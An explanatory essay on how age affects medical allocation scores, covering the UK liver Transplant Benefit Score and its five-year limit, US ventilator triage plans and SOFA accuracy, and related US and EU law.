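Suppose two patients need the same liver, and the doctors know exactly how long each would live with and without it. A 30-year-old would live 3 years without the transplant and 35 years with it. A 65-year-old would live 1 year without it and 15 years with it. The transplant would give the younger patient 32 more years and the older one 14.

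With a five-year limit, both patients count as living for 5 years after the transplant. The younger patient's gain becomes 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older patient's becomes 5 − 1 = 4 years, so the older patient gets the liver. The limit discards 30 of the younger patient's 35 years and only 10 of the older patient's 15. The gains then differ only because the younger patient can wait longer, which makes their gain smaller.

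| Years counted | Gain at age 30 | Gain at age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 14 |
| 20 | 17 | 14 |
| No limit | 32 | 14 |

The predictions in this example are perfect, so more data on young patients would change nothing.

### What the score does to younger patients

Attia and colleagues measured the effect of age in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They took blood results and ages from 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the transplant list. They combined these records with representative synthetic data, calculated each patient's score, and compared two age groups. The figures below are medians.

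| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the American and European severity formulas, but the older group's median allocation score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when they were not ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. These are modelled scores from one unit, not a record of who received livers.

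Almost all of the gap comes from the model of survival without a transplant, where the medians differ by 598 days, compared with 26 days in the model of survival after one. A younger patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant could score at most 965, even if certain to live five years after the operation. More than three-quarters of the older patients scored above that.

A shortage of young patients in the training data could still have made the predictions less accurate, but the error would have to be very large to account for the gap. For the typical younger patient to score 1,317, predicted survival without a transplant would have to fall from 861 days to 256. If the 861-day prediction is roughly right, the five-year limit explains why younger patients score lower despite having more years to gain.

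Attia and co-workers caution that biases in waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the predictions. One likely bias is that before 2018 centres gave livers to the sickest patients first, so the developers rarely saw how long those patients would have lived without one. The score has also made a serious error. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without it, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years. The 2022 update was meant to correct this. Checking calibration by age band would show whether the model makes a similar error for young patients.

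### The warning, the press investigation and the critique

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the score launched. It argued that the limit underestimates what younger patients gain, and that the score ignores the greater number of years lost when a young person dies. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the objection in full in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They also quote the developers' reason for the limit, that longer follow-up data were not readily available.

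The public debate began with a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it featured Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who discovered by accident that a score would decide her priority. Her doctors knew little about the score, could not override it, and had no way to appeal. She learned how it treated age from an online calculator built by independent researchers. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh modelling suggests that his claim is slightly too strong, since very ill younger patients could reach a high score.

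BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. If "four times longer" means four times as long, younger patients waited about 210 days and those over 60 waited about 50.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the target, the quantity the model predicts. The service wanted to know how much life each patient would gain, but it predicted life gained within five years. They add that public explanations of the score focused on its inputs, although the target often matters more for fairness. A model trained to predict admission to intensive care would have the same kind of fault.

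### Accurate predictions and fair allocation

Deciding who should get a liver requires a rule as well as an accurate prediction. Before the launch, the service compared three rules. "Need" gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, "utility" to the patient who would live longest with it, and "benefit" to the patient whose life it would extend the most. In the two-patient example, need favours the 65-year-old. If only five years count, utility is a tie and benefit favours the 65-year-old. Over a lifetime, both utility and benefit favour the 30-year-old.

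The service simulated each rule on the patients who joined the list in 2013, when there were 1,287 registrations and 629 donors.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

In practice, the score mostly measures need. Ranking patients by need alone achieved the whole fall in deaths and 89% of the gain in patient-years. Narayanan and colleagues explain that most groups of patients are expected to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so expected survival barely affects the ranking.

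The service adopted the score because it would count benefit as well as urgency, which makes it harder to defend that result by arguing that the patient closest to death should come first. Others would also consider quality of life or how long a patient has already been ill. Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients found the bias especially unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it in childhood.

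### Deaths and survival since 2018

The health service defends the score on the grounds that difficult decisions are unavoidable and the system saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years (p < 0.0001). Patients also survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not worsen.

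The longer record is less clear. In the ninety-month review, among adults who joined the list for a planned transplant before the scheme began, 10 to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 6 to 12% in the periods since. At two years, the ranges are 12 to 14% before and 9 to 14% after. The pandemic disrupted several of the later years, and centres closed for part of them. Offering also changed from local to national on the same day as the formula changed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the score.

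According to Attia and co-workers, the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients and evened out death rates across ages. This is probably the best argument for it, because older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. In the ninety-month review, the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly between years (p = 0.00066), while the ages of people joining the list did not (p = 0.40).

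But a count of deaths weighs a death at 30 and a death at 65 equally. The simulated patient-years do not measure total years of life either if they stop at five years. A scheme could reduce deaths on the list and still lose years of life, as in the two-patient example.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the committee to reconsider the weight on age and to count more than five years of survival, now that longer records exist. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties.

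In its September draft, the committee proposed a simpler score based on need, extra points for groups the score disadvantages, and an appeals process. PSC Support responded in *NLOS*, welcoming the draft's recommendation 3.1 that the new scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable". That wording does not necessarily mean dropping age.

In December 2025, the service's transplant medical director, Manas, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh study, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the scheme's way of matching livers to patients.

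### Dropping age

Suppose the two patients in the example have identical blood results, and the training data contain equal numbers of people like each of them. A model without age would predict 2 years of survival without a transplant for both. With the five-year limit, each would gain 3 years from a transplant, so they would tie.

The two patients tie because both predictions are wrong. The model predicts twice the older patient's true survival without a transplant and only two-thirds of the younger patient's. The size of these errors depends on the age mix of the training data. If four-fifths of the training patients were like the 65-year-old, the model would predict 1.4 years for both patients, less than half the younger patient's true survival.

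Dropping age would bring the UK closer to the United States and Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. Neither scheme prioritises by age. It would probably also mean more deaths among older patients, if they do die sooner than younger patients with equally severe disease. It might not remove the whole age effect, because the score also uses the cause of the liver disease, and some causes are more common in the young. Narayanan and colleagues think dropping age is the easiest remedy to defend to the public, but they dislike it because removing sensitive inputs is usually ineffective.

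### Counting more than five years

A longer limit keeps the predictions for the first five years and adds new ones for later years. In the example, the order of the two patients doesn't change until the limit passes 17 years, because both would live for most of the added time. Real patients have some risk of dying every year, so the order would shift more gradually.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared the average survival of patients with and without a transplant over a period of well over five years.

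| Age | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7.64 | 12.57 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 5.81 | 12.24 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 4.81 | 11.11 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 2.82 | 6.49 | 3.67 |

On these figures, people aged 30 to 49 gain slightly more than those aged 50 to 69, but the youngest adults gain less than either group. The study counts only a limited number of years, so it leaves out most of a 25-year-old's later life. Patients who had transplants may also have differed in health from those who did not.

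Ten-year predictions are now feasible because, by the end of 2026, everyone in the 2006 to 2016 transplant records will have had their operation at least ten years ago. Predicting much further ahead would mean relying on operations from before 2010, or extrapolating. A shortage of young patients in the data would do the most harm to these longer predictions, because the extra years of survival they count would mainly be young patients' years.

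A longer limit would also give more weight to survival after the transplant, which moves the score towards the utility rule. In the 2013 simulation, that rule led to about twice as many deaths and removals as the need or benefit rule. More older patients would probably die on the list.

### Reserving offers for younger patients

Reserving some livers for a group of patients changes who gets them without changing any prediction. The scheme already does this for patients with rarer conditions that the score does not suit. For each liver, the computer randomly chooses which list gets the offer, and at launch the list for rarer conditions had a 3% chance. Over the first ninety months, that list was assigned 491 of 4,910 livers (10%), and named patients on it received 209 of those.

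If the service reserved 10 of every 100 livers for patients under 40, and all ten went to people like the 30-year-old instead of people like the 65-year-old, the total years of life gained within five years would fall by 20, while the total gained over whole lifetimes would rise by 180. A committee would have to decide openly how large a reserve is fair and justify its choice. Narayanan and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the score but constraining the results so that the ages of recipients match an agreed target.

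The drawback is an abrupt cutoff, which would exclude a 41-year-old from the reserve. The service would also need to rank the people inside it, which the current score could do reasonably well because patients of similar age differ less in the years that the limit ignores. A rule that names an age group is also open to the ethical and legal objections that critics raised against ventilator triage plans.

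NHS Blood and Transplant has accepted an explicit age priority for another organ, the heart. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children waited five times longer than adults for a heart, and that the old rules put them behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would have much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

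## Ventilator triage plans and the law on age as an input

While the UK was using a liver score that favoured older patients, American officials were pressing states to take age out of their plans for rationing ventilators. These plans, called crisis standards of care, set out who gets treatment when there aren't enough beds, staff or machines for every critically ill patient. Many states published or revised theirs in early 2020, when it seemed that COVID-19 might exhaust the supply of ventilators.

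### How the 2020 plans used age

*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found detailed public ventilator plans for adults in 26 states as of May 2020. Eleven of the plans excluded some patients, such as people with certain advanced cancers or severe dementia. Most of the 26 plans ranked eligible patients by a score of how badly their organs were failing.

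At least eight plans considered age. Maryland gave younger patients priority in the first ranking, and Utah ranked patients by age, general health and estimated survival. Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and South Carolina used age to break ties between patients with the same priority.

### What changed after the complaints

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces federal law against discrimination in health care. In March 2020 it warned hospitals and states that this law still applied in an emergency. Disability-rights groups then filed complaints about several plans. The office resolved four cases over triage plans in 2020. In each, it accepted changes from the state and closed the case without deciding whether the plan had been illegal.

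Alabama's case came first. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), a 2010 document on ventilators appeared to treat age as a possible reason to exclude patients. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old document was still on some state websites. The state agreed to take it down and not to use "categorical age cutoffs" in future.

Utah made the clearest change on age. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports that the state removed its exclusions based on age, disability and functional impairment, and stopped considering long-term life expectancy. Utah still used age to break ties until November, when it removed that rule too, according to the Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020).

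The other two cases in 2020 were mainly about disability. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) does not mention age discrimination, and Pennsylvania's plan still used age to break ties in May, weeks after the case closed. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), doctors following Tennessee's new plan were to consider only the risk of imminent death, and not to lower a patient's priority because the patient's age meant they needed more resources.

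In January 2021 the office announced similar revisions in North Carolina, two regions of Texas and the Indian Health Service, as the American Hospital Association (2021) reported. Arizona followed in May with a change that stopped doctors from putting younger patients first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). Piscitello and colleagues had found no such priority in Arizona's plan a year earlier, so the state probably added it in between.

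Only two of the eight states whose plans gave weight to age in the 2020 review, Utah and Pennsylvania, are on the office's list of these cases in HHS's *Civil Rights and COVID-19*. Other states may have changed their plans without a case. Plans still differed after the complaints. *Winning the Lottery*, a simulation of six triage protocols, lists Maryland's and California's as counting age, one from the University of Pittsburgh as using it only to break ties, and those from Florida, New York and Nebraska as ignoring it.

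Individual assessments of each patient's chance of dying before, or very soon after, leaving hospital replaced age limits. HHS also advises against ranking patients by how long they would need a ventilator, because older and disabled patients may need one for longer. Following this advice can reduce the number of lives saved. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days, two others need it for 10 days each, and all three have a 60% chance of surviving with it. Treating the two saves 1.2 lives on average and treating the one saves 0.6, but a hospital that follows the advice can't give the two priority because they need less time.

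### An organ-failure score against age alone

Most plans estimated short-term survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. Patients with fewer points got higher priority. The score does not use age. Its designers meant it to describe complications in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, not to predict who would die.

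Raschke and co-workers tested the SOFA score on the patients these plans were written for. They started with 2,546 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia in 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States. Of these, 972 went on a ventilator after at least four hours of oxygen, and 675 of them had enough data to calculate a score. About 60% died or went to hospice care (ContagionLive, *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*). The AUROC was 0.59 for SOFA (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63) and 0.66 for age alone (0.62 to 0.70) (Healio, *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19*, 2021).

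Raschke's team suggested that SOFA did badly because most of these patients had only lung failure. Over 90% had 0 or 1 point for circulation, clotting and the liver, so those scores did little to distinguish between patients.

In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on COVID-19 patients at Yale's hospitals and on a large pre-pandemic database of intensive care patients.

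| Patients | Number | AUROC, SOFA | AUROC, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated, COVID-19 (Raschke) | 675 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| In hospital, COVID-19 (Sherak and colleagues) | 2,648 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| In intensive care, COVID-19 (Sherak and colleagues) | 642 | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| In intensive care, 2014–2015 (Sherak and colleagues) | 75,601 | 0.735 | 0.628 |

Age was a better predictor than SOFA for COVID-19, whose death rate climbs very steeply with age, but a worse one among the general intensive care patients in the last row. Sherak and colleagues doubt that a lack of variation explains SOFA's poor performance, because scores varied as much among their COVID-19 patients as in the older database. A state writing a plan for the next emergency doesn't know which of the two will predict better.

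The choice need not be between the two, since a score can include both. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, built one from 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested it on 10 around St. Louis. They used 7,660 adults who needed life support between 2020 and 2022, and sampled them so that 90% had COVID-19. Their formula is

score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

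so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. In St. Louis the AUROC rose from 0.54 with SOFA alone to 0.62 with age added. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which matches the Chicago figure.) New York's plan sorts patients into three SOFA tiers, and those tiers had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as drawing lots. One reason is that 77% of the St. Louis cases fell in the top-priority tier. New York would have broken those ties by lottery. In a state that broke ties by age, age would have decided most of them.

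Leaving age out of a triage plan can disadvantage younger patients by overestimating their risk of death and underestimating that of older patients. In St. Louis, patients under 40 had a slightly higher average SOFA score than patients over 80 (6.25 against 5.30). After Hermsen and colleagues adjusted the SOFA model to the local death rate, it predicted that 13% of the younger group and 14% of the older group would die, but the actual figures were 5% and 31%. The National Early Warning Score makes the same kind of error.

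Suppose a hospital could give life support to 100 people from only one of these two groups. Ranking patients by SOFA would tend to favour the over-80s, although about 69 of them would survive, against about 95 of the under-40s. The real difference may be smaller, because Hermsen and colleagues counted a move to hospice as a death. Patients or doctors probably decide to stop treatment more often in old age, which makes older patients look less likely to benefit from it. None of the 22 hospitals had to ration ventilators, so nobody knows how the scores would have worked in practice.

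### Effects on Black patients

Leaving age out also affects other groups, because groups differ in age. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) examined 111,885 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015 in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. Among patients in the highest-priority tier of Pennsylvania's system, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died. If the tiers had matched actual death rates, up to 15.6% of the Black patients would have moved up in priority in a severe shortage.

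Part of the reason is creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function. Black patients in the study were also nearly eight years younger on average. A smaller difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

Adding age should therefore remove some of the error, and it removed a little in the data of Hermsen and colleagues. In Chicago, 20.5% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death. SOFA alone predicted 23.6%, and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%. Among White patients, 25.9% of episodes ended in death, while SOFA alone predicted 22.9% and SOFA with age predicted 24.6%. Correcting the kidney points would probably reduce the error for Black patients more than adding age did.

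Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White patients with COVID-19 in how well SOFA ranked them by risk or in survival among those who scored 3 or more. But their study included only 673 Black patients, so they could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in Miller and colleagues' data.

### Should age count?

The philosopher John Harris argues that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to the chance, whether they have two years left or sixty. Roger Severino, who ran the Office for Civil Rights in 2020, made a similar point when he said that older people have "equal worth and dignity".

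If patients had a literally equal claim to a ventilator, hospitals would have to hold a lottery, but the office never asked for one. It lets hospitals rank patients by their chance of surviving the next few weeks. Someone who accepts that ranking needs a reason to count the difference between surviving a day and surviving a year but ignore the difference between one year and forty. The usual reason is that long-term survival is hard to predict. The Bazelon Center (2021), a disability-rights organisation, describes long-term predictions as full of speculation and stereotype. That is a fair objection to predicting survival over twenty years, but a much weaker one when comparing a 25-year-old with a 90-year-old.

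The "fair innings" view, which the health economist Alan Williams did much to develop, is that everyone should have the chance to live a normal lifespan, perhaps 70 years. Under this view, someone who hasn't reached that age has a stronger claim to treatment than someone who has. This differs from saving the most years, because a 30-year-old who would live five more years would come before a 75-year-old who would live fifteen.

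Any fixed age cutoff is hard to justify, since few people think that a person's claim to a ventilator suddenly weakens on their 70th birthday. A sliding scale avoids a sharp cutoff, but it puts a newborn ahead of a 20-year-old, which many people find wrong. The number of years lived is also a poor measure of what someone has had from life, since a 72-year-old may have been ill since childhood.

A third argument is that age might be different from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. Unlike a rule that favours one race, a rule that favours the young can treat everybody alike over a whole life, because it helps a person at 25 and disadvantages the same person at 80, as the philosopher Norman Daniels has argued.

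Giving younger patients priority treats people equally over a lifetime only if the rule lasts that long. An 80-year-old in 2020 was 30 in 1970, around the time ventilators became widely available in the United States, and never benefited from such a rule. The equal-treatment argument therefore suits a permanent scheme, such as one for allocating livers, better than an emergency plan that a state might use once.

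Hermsen and colleagues argue that age can also be counted without taking a view on any of this, simply because it helps predict who will survive. The objection that this treats a fit 80-year-old like the average 80-year-old also applies to SOFA, where every point treats a patient like the average of others with the same result. The weight given to age is a bigger problem. In the St. Louis data, ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, worth 3.9 points in the combined score, while the middle half of SOFA scores covered only 3 points. The score would therefore rank patients largely by age, and with an AUROC of 0.62 it would often rank them wrongly.

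### The Age Discrimination Act

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American hospitals, from excluding people or treating them worse because of their age. Its exceptions are broader than those in the laws on race. A programme may use age where necessary to its normal operation or to an objective set by statute, and may use reasonable factors other than age even if they affect age groups differently.

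HHS reads its own regulations under the Act as generally prohibiting any explicit use of age to refuse a benefit or lower someone's priority, even as one factor among several. A programme can still use age if it meets four conditions:

1. Age stands in for some other characteristic.
2. The programme has to measure or estimate that characteristic to operate normally or to meet a statutory objective.
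3. Age is a reasonable way to estimate it.
4. Measuring it directly in each person is impractical.

A programme that uses age has to prove that it meets the conditions for doing so. HHS therefore considers it generally inappropriate for a state to tell all its hospitals that they may use age, since each hospital would need its own justification.

Hermsen and colleagues argue that a triage score with age passes the test, because a hospital that wants to save the most lives has to estimate survival and cannot measure it in advance. Their argument is persuasive on the second and fourth conditions. The third is less certain, because age alone had an AUROC of 0.63 among general intensive care patients. A fixed age limit would be much harder to defend than a score, since it ignores everything else a doctor can learn about the patient.

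No court has decided the question. The office's guidance is not binding and does not completely ban the use of age. It cites with approval a December 2020 statement by the National Academy of Medicine and other organisations that clinical factors in a triage decision "may include age under limited circumstances". The Network for Public Health Law's *CSC Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) describes the guidance as centred on individual assessment, with age as a possible clinical factor. States dropped more than the law clearly required, probably because agreeing to the office's terms was quicker and safer than disputing them.

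### Decision tools that use age

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by age, in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a new rule under it, which includes a section, 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, so it includes SOFA-based triage plans.

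Since May 2025, Section 92.210 has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use age, race, sex or certain other characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It does not require them to remove age from these tools.

A hospital that searches for tools with age as an input would miss the problem in the triage plans. It would pass over SOFA, which has no age input, and flag the combined score, which predicts deaths at each age much better than SOFA does. The section's general ban on discrimination still covers SOFA, but the hospital would have to compare predicted and actual deaths by age band to find the problem.

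In October 2025, in a case brought by Tennessee and other states, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity (HHS press release, 2026). The other provisions "remain in force" (HHS official notice, 2026), so the duties on age should still apply. It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce them. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cites a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance as reasons for doubt.

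A second change in 2026 affects race more than age. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI, the civil-rights law on race, colour and national origin. HHS no longer treats a policy as discriminatory solely because its effects are unequal. SOFA does not use race as an input, so its error for Black patients is an unequal effect of this kind and is now harder to challenge under Title VI.

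Since 2025, another federal rule has required companies that want federal certification for their health-record software to give users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply with it. These include whether a tool uses date of birth as an input, how well its training data represented different groups of patients, and how it performed in tests. The rule leaves the choice of inputs to the developer. In December 2025 HHS proposed dropping the disclosure requirement, so a hospital can't assume that its supplier still has to provide this information.

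### European law on data and audits

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating skewed age distributions directly. Article 10 requires the data used to develop a "high-risk" AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and statistically appropriate for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. High-risk uses include triaging emergency patients. However, most American triage plans use a points score that a committee wrote by hand, which would probably not count as AI under the Act.

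Under the Act, training data must be representative for the system's intended purpose. A chest X-ray model sold only for adults would not need children in its training data, even if doctors used it on children. If the developer intended it for all ages, a dataset with almost no infants would be hard to defend. Removing age from the inputs would not change this, because the requirement applies to the patients in the data.

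The National Law Review (July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Developers sometimes give privacy as a reason for leaving age out of a dataset. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and genetic data but not age. An auditor comparing a model's errors across age bands still needs a legal basis for using the patients' diagnoses, which are health data, but adding their ages, unlike adding their ethnic origin, does not bring in another special category.

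Age is still personal data, and the regulation allows an auditor to keep only as much detail as the audit needs. Five-year bands will often be enough for adults but are too coarse for infants, since the X-ray models made very different errors at ages 1 and 4. An auditor could reasonably justify keeping infants' ages in months.
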